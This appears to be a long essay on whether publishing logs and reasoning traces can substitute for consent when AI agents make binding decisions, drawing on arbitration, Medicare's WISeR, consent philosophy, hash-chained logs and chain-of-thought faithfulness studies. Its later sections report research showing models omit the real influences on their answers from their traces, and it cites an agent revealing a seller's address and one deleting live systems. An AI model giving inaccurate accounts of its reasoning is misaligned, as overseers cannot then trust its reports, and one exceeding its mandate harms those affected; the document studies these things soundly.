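# Can transparency substitute for consent when AI agents make binding decisions?

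## Binding decisions, authority and legitimacy

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions itself, such as closing an account or paying a claim, rather than only giving advice. Companies and public bodies have started to give AI systems a part in decisions about other people, such as whether a seller may go on trading, whether an insurer will pay for an operation, or who owes what after a building job goes wrong. Many of the people affected never agreed to have software judge them. One proposed remedy is transparency, which means making information about a decision or a decision system available to outsiders. The idea is that people may not need to agree in advance if the organisation opens its records and lets everyone see how the agent reached its result. Whether that is right depends on whether transparency can supply what agreement would have supplied, namely authority, which is the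 right to make decisions that bind others and not just the power to do so.

### Advising and acting

A binding decision changes someone's rights, duties or options, and takes effect unless somebody overturns it. The decision subject is the person whose rights, duties or options it changes. The deployer is the company or public body that uses the agent and is responsible for it.

As a rough test, a decision is binding if it stands when every human involved does nothing, whereas a recommendation lapses. Meta's personal agent, Muse, has both advised and acted. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) describes a user who had Muse compile a daily digest of watches for sale on eBay, which the user could read or ignore. *Meta AI Shares Seller’s Address* (Kinchlow, 2026) reports that Muse gave out a Facebook Marketplace seller's pickup address and arranged a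 deal, and a buyer turned up unexpectedly at the man's home. eBay's user agreement draws a similar line by barring agents that place orders without human review, though the company has recently begun to block some agents from browsing as well.

Some of the most consequential systems now in use are close to that line. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution, opened its AI Arbitrator in November 2025. At launch, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the tool took only construction disputes between two parties who argue on documents alone. It now takes commercial cases too. The association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the steps. The parties upload their arguments and evidence, the AI summarises them, and the parties check the summaries. The AI then analyses the key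 issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, which the parties never see, revises it as needed and issues the award.

The American Arbitration Association says its tool is "not an autonomous agent", and by the do-nothing test it is right, because an unsigned draft binds nobody. But under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both parties consent to have the AI "make a preliminary decision", and the AI also selects the human who will review it. The award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. An arbitrator who signs the draft unaltered has formally decided the case, but the parties cannot see how much of the decision was the arbitrator's own. In Canada, a recent decision set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI, according to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*. Such reliance would be hard to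 detect in an award that contained no glaring errors.

Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for older people, is a second case in which AI comes close to making the decision. On 1 January 2026 the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), launched WISeR, a six-year trial in which AI helps determine in advance whether certain procedures, from skin substitutes to diagnostic knee surgery, are medically necessary. The trial covers six states and could affect nearly 6.5 million patients, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics*. The contractor has 72 hours to process a request, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The AI does not refuse anyone by itself, since a human clinician must review refusals, and patients and providers keep their rights of appeal, as the trade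 publication HIT Consultant (2025) notes. As in arbitration, whether the clinician's review amounts to a fresh decision depends on what the clinician does in the time available.

### A suspended seller

An invented case is easier to reason about because no human has to sign off on the decision. A woman earns most of her income by restoring old cameras and selling them through an online marketplace. One night the marketplace's AI agent processes a run of refund demands on her account, classes them as a sign of fraud, suspends her and freezes her balance before any employee looks at the case. The terms she accepted when she signed up reserve a right to suspend accounts but do not mention an AI agent. The marketplace then publishes the agent's log, which is a record made at the time of what the agent received, did and changed. It also publishes the agent's reasoning trace, which is the text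 the model wrote while working towards its action.

*Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a British seller whose business stopped trading when Amazon shut its account, after two weeks of fake orders, refund demands and counterfeit complaints. The business would have had to stop trading whether staff or software made the decision.

### Four people an agent may bind

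Consent here means a person's voluntary and informed permission for something that would otherwise wrong them. How far a decision lacks consent depends on who is subject to it.

Consent is most likely to come from the user who sent the agent. Someone who tells a personal agent to sell a bicycle has chosen the tool and set the task, and can usually call it off. Even so, she may not have agreed to each step, and some of the agent's decisions are about her. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Lazar (2024) points out that developers train language models on lists of principles that overlap and conflict, so the model does much of the interpreting. When it refuses a user's request, it decides what that user may do.

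The arbitration scheme is a very good example of parties agreeing by contract to accept an agent's rulings. Both sides must opt in to the AI-led process for the particular dispute, and they can agree at the start that the award will be advisory only. If the respondent declines, the claimant gets the $2,500 filing cost back. But if the original contract already required arbitration with the Association, declining the AI leads to traditional arbitration with the same body rather than to court, so the respondent has more freedom over how the dispute is judged than over whether it is judged.

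Consent weakens quickly when someone depends on a service and cannot bargain. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, describe three situations in which people have no real choice about being subject to automated decisions: the only provider of a service uses them, every provider in the sector uses them, or the providers that don't are out of practical reach. These situations combine in WISeR. CMS presents the trial as voluntary, but providers in the six states must comply with its review processes, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Their patients have even less say. A patient who switched to a private Medicare plan would probably face algorithms there too, since private insurers widely use them to approve and deny coverage, according to Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*. Stone and Mittelstadt add that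 poorer and more marginal people have the fewest alternatives. They conclude that consent can at best justify automated decisions where little is at stake.

The last case is a third party who never dealt with the agent. Suppose a man left a camera with the seller to sell on commission, and his share of the price is in the frozen balance. He has no account with the marketplace and may never have heard of its agent. He has not consented, because nobody can consent to something they do not know about. A large outsider can sometimes protect itself by shutting agents out, as eBay does, but the man with the camera cannot.

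The seller is formally a contracting party because she accepted the terms by ticking a box, but her position seems much closer to the patient's, since most of her income depends on one marketplace and she had no chance to negotiate. How much her acceptance counts depends on what makes consent valid.

### Power and authority

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as one-way control, in which A can shape B's prospects, options and attitudes but B cannot do the same to A. By this definition, the marketplace has power over the seller. Lazar does not think power is bad in itself, and he grants that it can protect the weak from the strong, but he claims that it always faces three objections. It exposes people to the risk of wrongful interference, it places some above others, and it leaves those below living on terms they did not help set.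 A good enough result may outweigh these objections, but it does not remove them. To remove them, the holder of power must have a right to it and use it in the right way.

Authority is a lot to claim over a stranger, because it changes what the decision subject ought to do. The seller might discover a software fault that would let her withdraw her own money despite the freeze. If the marketplace has only power, she runs a risk by using the fault, but it is hard to see whom she wrongs. If the marketplace has authority, she has a duty to leave the money where it is, at least for now, even if she is innocent and the agent has made a mistake. On Lazar's account, a right to govern gives others a duty not to resist, and normally some reason to comply.

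Lazar allows that an AI system itself exercises power when it makes decisions that materially affect people and that its designers and deployers could not foresee and control in advance, but he says this does not make the system morally responsible. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) develops the point about responsibility by distinguishing two meanings of "autonomous". Engineers call a system autonomous when it runs without a prompt at each step, whereas philosophers after Kant use the word for a being that can give itself moral law, which no current AI system can do. When an agent deletes a company's live systems, calling it autonomous draws attention away from the people who set its permissions, designed its training and approved its release. The two positions are compatible, since an agent can exercise power over the seller without being able to answer for it. The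 claim to authority therefore has to belong to the marketplace that deploys the agent. Outside firms that design such systems may need a justification of their own, as Stone and Mittelstadt argue, because their choices also affect the seller.

Stone and Mittelstadt assume that a power which already has a proper basis doesn't need a second one, and they think many lenders and employers who use automated systems may be in that position. But where automation brings in new parties or substantially changes how decisions are made, they see a new relationship that needs its own justification. They reject the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's view that AI creates no such need when it enters systems that were already coercive. The law already lets companies close accounts, but the seller's case could still go either way, depending on how much automation changes the decision. The change is small if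 software applies the same rule a clerk did, and much larger if an agent works out for itself what counts as fraud.

### Legitimacy, and three questions about power

Power is legitimate if someone holds and uses it by right, whatever people believe about it. Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among people subject to that power, that it is legitimate. The two can differ greatly. Stone and Mittelstadt cite Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. They expect the gap to be wider for automated systems, partly because people stop questioning institutions that have become part of daily life, and partly because computation seems objective. Perceived legitimacy still matters in practice, since a company that loses public support may have to change its behavior. But a survey in which most sellers approved of the agent would measure only perceived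 legitimacy.

Philosophers who work on the subject ask three questions of any power:

- Who may decide? For the seller, this asks what entitles the marketplace, acting through its agent, to settle whether she trades.
- How must they decide? This covers procedure: known rules, like treatment of like cases, a chance to see the evidence and answer it, and some means of holding the powerful to these standards.
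- For what ends may they decide? Stopping fraud is a good purpose for a freeze. Earning interest on sellers' money would not be.

Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. In particular, Lazar denies that good procedure settles who may decide, as do Stone and Mittelstadt.

Lazar, Stone and Mittelstadt use these terms differently. Lazar uses "authority" for the first question and "legitimacy" for the second, so power is legitimate, in his sense, when its holder stays within the rules on its use. Stone and Mittelstadt use "legitimacy" for the first question, as Lazar concedes most political philosophers do. Legitimacy as defined above is broader than Lazar's term because it covers both the holding of power and its use. Authority has the same meaning here as it does in Lazar's work.

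Consent is one possible answer to the question of who may decide. Another is authorisation, a group's grant of authority to a decision-maker, usually through democratic procedures, which Lazar thinks is the proper source of any right to govern. Transparency most obviously bears on how a decision is made, but the substitution argument requires it to bear on who may decide as well. Suppose an AI agent makes a binding decision about someone who has not validly consented to its deciding, and the deployer opens the log and the reasoning trace to her and to the public. She might find the record fair and even come to accept the result, but the substitution argument succeeds only if the transparency gives the decision the authority her consent would have given it.

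## What consent does and what counts as consent

Consent changes what one person may do to another. It can turn a trespass into a dinner party, as the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd writes in "The Moral Magic of Consent" (1996). Similarly, a surgeon who cuts into a patient without consent commits an assault, but the same cut is treatment if the patient agreed to the operation. By agreeing, she waived her right not to be cut, for this surgeon and this operation.

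Consent can also create duties. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) distinguish permission, which gives others access to something a person's rights would otherwise protect, from commitment, which puts people under obligations to each other. A person can give one without the other. A boxer who enters the ring permits his opponent to hit him but has no duty to stand still. Authority over the camera seller requires both. Her permission would remove her complaint about the freeze, and her commitment would explain why she must not take the money even if a software fault let her.

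Political philosophers turn to consent because it seems to reconcile power with freedom. As Stone and Mittelstadt set out the argument, someone who gives up some of her freedom because she judges this to be in her interests is still directing her own life, and the power she grants is an extension of her freedom. Consent must therefore meet strict conditions. If she agreed in ignorance, or because she had no choice, the agreement doesn't express her judgement.

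### What makes consent valid

Medical ethicists have worked on these conditions the longest. Pistilli and Trevelin recount that since the 1970s they have asked whether the patient is capable of deciding, has adequate information and chooses voluntarily. Nobody doubts that the seller is capable of deciding. The conditions that are hard to meet with AI agents are knowledge, voluntariness, a communicated act and the power to withdraw.

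People can consent without complete knowledge. Patients consent to anaesthesia without knowing any pharmacology, but they need a fair idea of who will do what to them, what could go wrong and what they could choose instead. The seller would similarly need to know that an AI agent may suspend her, on roughly what grounds, how that would affect her money and how she could get the decision reversed.

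Voluntariness is harder to define. Stone and Mittelstadt require reasonable alternatives, but we think a patient's consent to a life-saving operation is valid even though she has no reasonable alternative. One explanation is that the surgeon did not make her ill and only adds to her options. Alan Wertheimer builds a test on this idea in *Coercion* (1987), where an offer is coercive if refusing it would leave someone worse off than she is morally entitled to be. By that test, a new seller who reads "accept our agent or sell elsewhere" is probably not coerced, since no marketplace owes her an account. An established seller who built her business while employees reviewed suspensions has a better case that she is coerced, although it depends on whether she was entitled to keep the old arrangement. More sellers' consent is therefore valid under Wertheimer's test than under Stone and Mittelstadt's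 requirement.

Some philosophers, including Hurd, think consent is a state of mind and words or signatures are only evidence of it. That may be right for permission, but a commitment is something one person makes to another, and the marketplace can't hold the seller to one she only considered privately. European data protection law likewise requires "a clear affirmative act".

The power to withdraw matters most where permission is open-ended. A volunteer in a drug trial may leave halfway through, but consent to a decision-maker would be useless if the loser could withdraw after hearing the result, so the right to withdraw has to be more limited here. It seems enough that people can leave before the next decision and know when it will be too late to withdraw from the current one. The seller can close her account whenever she likes, but she cannot take her money while the balance is frozen,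 so the marketplace still has power over her after she leaves.

### Why automated decisions usually fail these conditions

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that automated decision systems usually fail on both knowledge and voluntariness. They distinguish two kinds of opacity that limit knowledge. Systems are operationally opaque when companies keep them proprietary and the people affected can't tell when or how they are used. Systems are technically opaque when even someone with full access would struggle to say how inputs lead to outputs. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining models, but how useful these are to non-experts is still an open question, and a model with millions of interdependent features may allow only a simplified account.

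Stone and Mittelstadt add that, besides the model itself, a person might need to understand what data the developers trained it on, how the organisation built it into its procedures, and what those choices mean for the results she is likely to get. She would not learn any of this from a more interpretable model, so organisations would have to document and disclose it. Stone and Mittelstadt think better practice could fix much of the operational opacity. They are less hopeful about technical opacity because some of the public cannot or will not learn enough about how the systems work.

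This last requirement looks too strict, since patients can consent to treatment without knowing pharmacology. The seller needs a reliable idea of how the agent will treat her, which she could have without understanding its internals. Even this is difficult when the agent works out for itself what counts as fraud. She can read a clerk's rule, such as "suspend after five refund demands in a day", and know what to avoid. The log of one suspension records what the agent did once, which helps her predict the next decision only if the agent is consistent.

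Stone and Mittelstadt consider involuntariness the more serious problem. For instance, a defendant whose court uses a risk-assessment tool cannot go to another court. Because poorer people have the fewest alternatives, a society that relied on consent alone would subject them to illegitimate systems more often than richer people.

Their conclusion that consent suits only low-stakes uses follows from what a person gives up by refusing. Someone who dislikes an automated film recommendation can do without the film, but nobody can reasonably expect her to do without medical care or her income.

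The stakes are only a rough guide, though, because consent depends on how much a person loses by saying no. The parties to a dispute over a large building contract can consent to an unusual way of settling it, despite the high stakes, if a good ordinary way remains open to them.

The seller could learn a lot from transparency, but it gives her no new alternatives, since she still depends on the same marketplace after reading the log.

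### Tacit consent and the seller who keeps trading

Perhaps she agrees by continuing to sell on the marketplace. Suppose the marketplace lifts the suspension after three weeks and publishes the log and the reasoning trace. She reads them and lists her cameras again. The marketplace could say that she now knows how its agent works and has accepted it.

John Locke made a similar claim about governments in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Few people expressly agree to obey a state, so Locke held that anyone who owns or uses any part of its territory tacitly consents, and must obey its laws for as long as they do so. Lodging somewhere for a week is enough, and so is travelling freely on the highway.

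David Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that a peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. He compared the peasant to a man carried onto a ship asleep, who does not consent to the captain's authority by staying on board when he would drown if he left. Hume added that staying can express consent only if the person believes the matter depends on his choice. Unlike Hume's passenger, the seller joined the marketplace willingly. But she joined under terms that did not mention an AI agent, and leaving would now cost her most of her income.

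The philosopher A. John Simmons accepts that silence can be consent. His example, in "Tacit Consent and Political Obligation" (1976), is a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, and everyone has agreed. Simmons gives five conditions for silence or inaction to count in this way, and the seller's return to trading can be checked against each of them:

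1. *It must be clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person must be aware of this.* The log tells her what the agent did. Unless the marketplace also tells her that relisting a camera will count as agreement, she has no reason to think she is answering a question.
2. *There must be a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and she must know how to object.* Publishing a log does not open any such period.
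3. *The point at which objections are no longer allowed must be clear.* Without a period for objecting, there is no such point.
4. *The means of objecting must be reasonable and reasonably easy.* The only way she can refuse the agent is to stop selling there, which means closing most of her business.
5. *The consequences of objecting must not be extremely detrimental to her.* Losing most of her income is extremely detrimental.

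Her trading therefore fails all five conditions, although the log gives her some of the background she would need to meet the one about awareness. The marketplace could do much better by writing to every seller to say that its agent will decide suspensions from the first of March, and that anyone who prefers an employee to decide can choose this by replying within thirty days, at no cost. A seller who read the message and let the date pass would have consented tacitly, though it is unclear how many would read it, since people often accept terms unread. This policy does better because it offers a human reviewer, which the marketplace could do without publishing a single log.

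Consent permits only what comes after it. Even if relisting her cameras counted as agreement, it would cover the agent's later decisions about her, not the original suspension. She might forgive the marketplace for the suspension, but forgiveness presupposes that the marketplace did wrong.

### What she would have agreed to

Simmons separates acts that express consent from acts that only show a person would consent if asked. The marketplace might settle for the second kind and argue that any sensible seller who read the log would have accepted the agent, since fraud drives away buyers and that hurts honest sellers.

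Ronald Dworkin answered this kind of argument in "The Original Position" (1973), a review of John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls derives principles from an agreement that people would make if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose he owned a painting and would have sold it for $100 on Monday, when he did not know its value. If he found out on Tuesday that it was valuable, nobody could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed on Monday.

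Dworkin saw some value in such arguments, because showing that people would have agreed to a rule may be a way of showing that the rule is fair. But then its fairness is the reason for following it, and the imagined agreement adds nothing. Applied to the marketplace, the argument shows at most that the agent's fraud checks are sensible. It does not establish that the agent is entitled to make binding decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of an excellent investor who cares about the welfare of a friend who spends recklessly. The investor is still not entitled to manage the friend's money.

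Hypothetical consent seems to matter in some cases. Doctors operate on an unconscious patient partly because she would have wanted it, and if they know she would have refused, for instance on religious grounds, they have a strong reason to stop. David Enoch's "Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy" (2017) defends a role for it along these lines. It distinguishes having the final say over one's life from living by one's own deep commitments, and argues that what a person would have agreed to can bear on the second even when nobody asked her. This may be right, but it doesn't help the marketplace much, because the question there is who has the final say over the seller's account. And unlike doctors with an unconscious patient, the marketplace could easily have emailed the seller to ask.

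### Refusals that do not count

Some consent is void, such as consent given at gunpoint. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund asks why some refusals should not be void too. In his example, a flight attendant tells an able passenger to help the injured after a crash, and the passenger refuses to take orders from her. Estlund thinks the refusal is wrong and therefore does not release the passenger, who is under her authority just as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent, and he applies it to anyone who would be wrong to refuse, even though they have not actually consented.

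This is the most promising of the three weaker forms of consent for the marketplace, because it doesn't require the seller to have done anything. Transparency could also help establish it. If the logs showed that the agent was accurate and quick, and that fraud would ruin buyers without it, they would be evidence that refusing to accept the agent was wrong.

The seller's refusal would have to be wrong, though, and that is hard to show. She probably would be wrong to insist that nobody ever check her account for fraud, but that doesn't make her wrong to refuse this agent, which acts at night with no employee looking at the case. In the crashed plane, one person is in charge and there is no time to arrange anything else. The marketplace could have a person look at the case before freezing her balance, or hold back only the disputed sums. As long as it can afford such options, she can reasonably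 reject the method while accepting its purpose. A marketplace under a sudden attack by fraudsters, with thousands of accounts to check within the hour, would have a better argument for a short freeze.

Daniel Koltonski's reply to Estlund, "Normative Consent and Authority" (2013), argues that the principle relies on a situation that it also rules out. To find out whether the passenger is bound, Estlund has us imagine that someone offers him the chance to consent and ask whether he would be wrong to refuse. In that imagined situation, he must not yet be under the attendant's authority, or he would have nothing to consent to. But if refusing would be wrong, the principle implies that he is already under her authority. One could avoid this problem by dropping the imagined offer and saying that the emergency itself puts the passenger under a duty to follow the attendant. That seems plausible,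 but then the emergency explains the authority, and calling it a kind of consent is misleading.

### Two parties who really do consent

Both parties consent in the full sense when they use the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator. The claimant must state its agreement on the Association's platform. The respondent then has ten business days to agree, and the timetable for submissions starts only once it has.

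As of March 2026, the AI Arbitrator had not yet produced an award, partly because both sides must agree to use it, either in advance or once they are in dispute, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's briefing *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Parties have evidently felt free to withhold that agreement. A marketplace that imposed its agent on every seller would not be held up by the need for agreement.

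The scheme does fairly well on knowledge. Parties can try a companion tool, the Resolution Simulator, to see this sort of reasoning before they commit to it. Quinn Emanuel describes the tool as producing a non-binding outcome from one side's submission. The advertised benefits deserve more caution. The American Arbitration Association's website attributes time savings of 20–25% and cost savings of at least 35% to "early results". Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published in October 2025, before the launch, gave the same figures but attributed them to "early testing". A party that agrees because of these numbers may be relying on tests rather than finished cases.

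Once both sides have agreed to a binding decision, neither can withdraw on its own. Under the American Arbitration Association's rules, a case leaves the platform if both parties agree to remove it, if it involves more than two parties, or if the Association finds it unsuitable for the platform. The parties can also agree to pause the case for thirty days and try mediation. After the award, the arbitrator may correct clerical or arithmetical errors but may not reconsider the decision.

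The scheme is also much less open than the marketplace in the seller's case. The parties check the AI's summaries, and Quinn Emanuel thinks this may make the process more transparent than an ordinary arbitration with the Association. But they never see the AI's draft award or its analysis of the key issues, and the Association keeps the whole matter confidential from everyone else. The award still has authority over the two parties because they agreed to the process knowing that parts of it would be closed to them. The marketplace publishes everything but has no such agreement. Consent also has legal value. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, a law firm's commentary on the launch, notes that requiring both parties to agree reduces the risk that one later accuses the tribunal of exceeding its powers by using AI.

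The parties' agreement also limits what the Association may do. They accepted the AI's preliminary decision on the understanding that a human would review it. An arbitrator who signed the draft without reading it would therefore be imposing a decision neither party had consented to, even though the award would look the same.

Consent would be weaker if companies started writing the AI process into their standard contracts. A small subcontractor who needs the work might then accept the clause for the same reason the seller ticked her box. Each case follows the rules in force when it is filed, so someone who agrees years in advance also accepts any changes the Association makes in the meantime.

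### Consenting for oneself and for others

Each party to an arbitration agrees on its own behalf, whereas with a personal agent, one person agrees and the agent then deals with other people. A man who tells his agent to sell a bicycle gives it some of his own powers, such as naming a price and accepting an offer, but he can't give it powers he doesn't have. If the agent promises a buyer that a neighbour will be at home to hand over the bicycle, the neighbour has no duty to stay in. A buyer who accepts the agent's price does have to pay, because she accepted it herself and not because the seller trusted his software.

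The refund demands on the camera seller's account might have come from agents too, and each buyer may have fully consented to what the agent did in his name. That consent is a reason to treat the demand as the buyer's own and hold him answerable for it, but it doesn't oblige the seller to accept the demand as justified. Likewise, the marketplace chose and approved its fraud agent, but that approval binds only the marketplace.

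Even a user who agrees to use an agent has not thereby agreed to everything it does. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia. They point out that one instruction can set off a long chain of interdependent actions, and that each step makes it harder to trace who is responsible. This is expert judgement, not measurement, but arithmetic shows why the length of the chain matters. Suppose a user would approve 99 of every 100 steps his agent takes, and that the steps are independent. In a fifty-step task, the chance that he would object to at least one step is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

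Pistilli and Trevelin call a similar difficulty with personal data the scope problem. A voice actor agrees to record material for audiobooks, and the resulting model can then imitate him endorsing a politician or giving financial advice. He could not have weighed these uses when he agreed, because nobody had listed them or could have listed them all. Someone who tells an agent to "sell my bicycle" likewise cannot weigh in advance everything it might do along the way, such as messaging strangers, revealing an address or accepting a part exchange.

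People give human agents broad permissions, usually without trouble. A client who tells a solicitor to buy a house does not approve each letter. But the solicitor knows from long custom which decisions to refer back to the client, and she can lose her licence for ignoring her professional duties to him. An AI agent has no licence to lose, and whether it refers a decision back depends on its training and settings. If the user had to approve every step, the scope of his consent would be formally clear, but he would lose most of the benefit of having an agent and would probably soon approve steps without reading them.

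Limiting the kinds of action an agent can take is a more practical way to keep it within what the user meant. The user can set a minimum price, forbid the agent to share his address, and require it to ask before doing anything irreversible. The last limit matters most because withdrawing consent affects only what the agent does afterwards. The Facebook Marketplace seller whose address Muse gave out could stop using the agent, but the buyer already knew where he lived.

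## What logs and reasoning traces show

The marketplace that suspended the camera seller published a log and a reasoning trace. People call both transparency, along with explanations of what caused a decision and justifications for it. The seller could get any one of these without the others, and each would help her with something different.

### Four things called transparency

Suppose a seller's account receives nine refund demands within an hour. The AI agent looks up her sales history, writes a few paragraphs of reasoning, suspends her account and freezes $4,180.

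The log lists the demands that came in, the records the agent opened and the commands it issued, with the time of each. She can use it to check facts, and might notice that two of the nine demands concern the same camera. But she could read a complete log and still not know why nine demands led to a suspension instead of a warning.

According to the reasoning trace, nine demands in an hour is far above normal for a shop this size, this pattern often appears when a seller is about to disappear with buyers' money, and a freeze would limit the loss.

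An explanation identifies the factors that changed the outcome. Suppose the agent is harsher on sellers from her postcode because many fraud cases in its training data came from there, and that a seller elsewhere with the same nine demands would have received a warning. Her postcode is then part of the explanation, even though it does not appear in the trace.

A justification gives the reasons a decision is correct, regardless of who made it or how. If the marketplace's rules permit a freeze when buyers prove they received empty boxes, and four buyers sent photographs of empty boxes, the photographs justify the freeze even if the agent never opened them.

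An accurate explanation can show that a decision had no good justification. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues describe an example in "Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" (2019). The algorithm helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care by predicting what each patient would cost. It was clear that the score measured predicted cost, but cost was a poor measure of need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm passed over many Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected. Explaining in more detail how the algorithm predicted cost would not have fixed this problem.

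A faithful trace reports the factors that produced the decision, so it is also an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a 2025 Oxford-led paper by Barez, Wu and colleagues, uses a stricter definition. The stated reasons must affect the answer and include everything relevant that did, and the reasoning must also be sound. By this definition, a trace that openly gave the postcode as the reason would be unfaithful, because the reasoning is bad. It seems better to keep accuracy and soundness separate, since the seller would need an accurate report of a bad reason to make a complaint.

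### Making a log hard to rewrite

A log is poor evidence if the marketplace can edit it after she complains. Engineers can make such edits detectable with a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text gives a different one. In a chain, each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it. If *e*ᵢ is entry number *i* and *H* is the hash function, the fingerprint is

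*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

In a toy version that can be worked out by hand, a number stands for each entry. Each new fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous fingerprint by 31, adding the new entry's number and dividing by 997. The chain starts from zero.

1. The agent receives 9 refund demands. 31 × 0 + 9 = 9, so the fingerprint is 9.
2. The agent gives the account a fraud score of 91. 31 × 9 + 91 = 370, so the fingerprint is 370.
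3. The agent freezes $4,180. 31 × 370 + 4,180 = 15,650, which leaves a remainder of 695.

The marketplace sends the last fingerprint, 695, to somebody it does not control. A month later, an employee who wants the suspension to look more justified changes the 9 refund demands to 23. Anyone who has the log can now recompute the chain.

| Entry | Fingerprint in the original log | Fingerprint after the edit |
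|---|---|---|
| Refund demands received | 9 | 23 |
| Fraud score of 91 | 370 | 804 |
| $4,180 frozen | 695 | 191 |

Editing only the first entry changed every fingerprint after it. The result is now 191 instead of 695, so this cannot be the log that existed when the marketplace sent the fingerprint. A forger could defeat this toy function by adjusting another entry until the result was 695 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

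Without the copy held outside the company, the marketplace could edit the first entry, recompute the whole chain and present the result as the original. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking records in a chain like this in "How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document" (1991). Their company, Surety, later printed a fingerprint every week in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times*, so a forger would have had to alter the newspaper in every library that kept it. The marketplace also has to send its fingerprint out quickly, because until then it can still write whatever it likes in the log.

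Even a perfect chain protects only the entries it contains. If the agent consulted an outside firm's risk score and nothing recorded this, the fingerprints still match. Such gaps are less likely when the software around the agent automatically records every file the agent opens and every command it issues than when the agent writes its own log. An auditor could also look for such gaps by comparing the log with records that other people hold, such as the outside firm's bills.

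A tamper-evident log also does not ensure that its inputs are true. Amazon closed a British seller's account after two weeks of fake orders and refund demands. Such a log would have preserved the fakes unaltered.

The chain also doesn't establish that the agent was entitled to act. Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, argues that anyone examining a contested transaction should first look for the mandate, meaning who authorised the agent and within what limits. He describes a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which an agent had permission to pay refunds under $25. An $18 refund went through, and a control outside the model stopped a $40 one. A record of the mandate would let the seller check whether the marketplace had allowed its agent to freeze sums as large as hers. But the mandate comes from the marketplace, so it doesn't establish whether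 the marketplace has authority over her.

### Testing traces with planted hints

The log cannot show whether the nine refund demands were the agent's real reason, and the trace is evidence of this only if it is faithful. Many researchers assume that traces are faithful. Barez and colleagues estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in medicine (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27).

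The most direct test is to plant a factor in the prompt and check whether it appears in the trace. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by reordering the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose A for new questions where it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The traces contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers but, as Barez and colleagues recount, no mention of the pattern.

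*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models trained to reason at length disclose what influenced their answers. The researchers asked each multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly caused the change, so they counted how many of those traces mentioned it. About 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did, and about 39% of DeepSeek-R1's. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking trace is not a sign of faithfulness.

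These models are old, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones. The experiment's design is still the best guide to what could go wrong for the seller because her postcode, like the professor's remark, shifts the outcome, and the model can easily write a plausible argument that doesn't mention it.

Omission does not require anything like an intention to deceive. Barez and colleagues describe work in which Anthropic researchers traced the internal computation that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with a memorised pattern for the last digits. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. It had presumably learned from human writing how people explain addition, and learned separately how to add.

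### Removing steps from the reasoning

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used a test that needs no planted factor. They had 16 models, chosen as the frontier of the time, answer questions in written steps, then deleted one step at a time and checked whether the answer changed. On 486 medical questions, deleting any single step changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time. When GPT-5.4 classified film reviews as positive or negative, deleting a step changed its answer 0.1% of the time.

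Other models gave very different results. Deleting a step changed the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini 74–88% of the time on five of the six tasks, and those of DeepSeek-R1 more than 90% of the time on school mathematics. Basu and Chakraborty attribute this dependence to training by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, although xAI, one of the companies they compare, has not disclosed how it trained its model. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary did not produce the same dependence. It wrote about 18 steps instead of 12, but the share of steps that mattered rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

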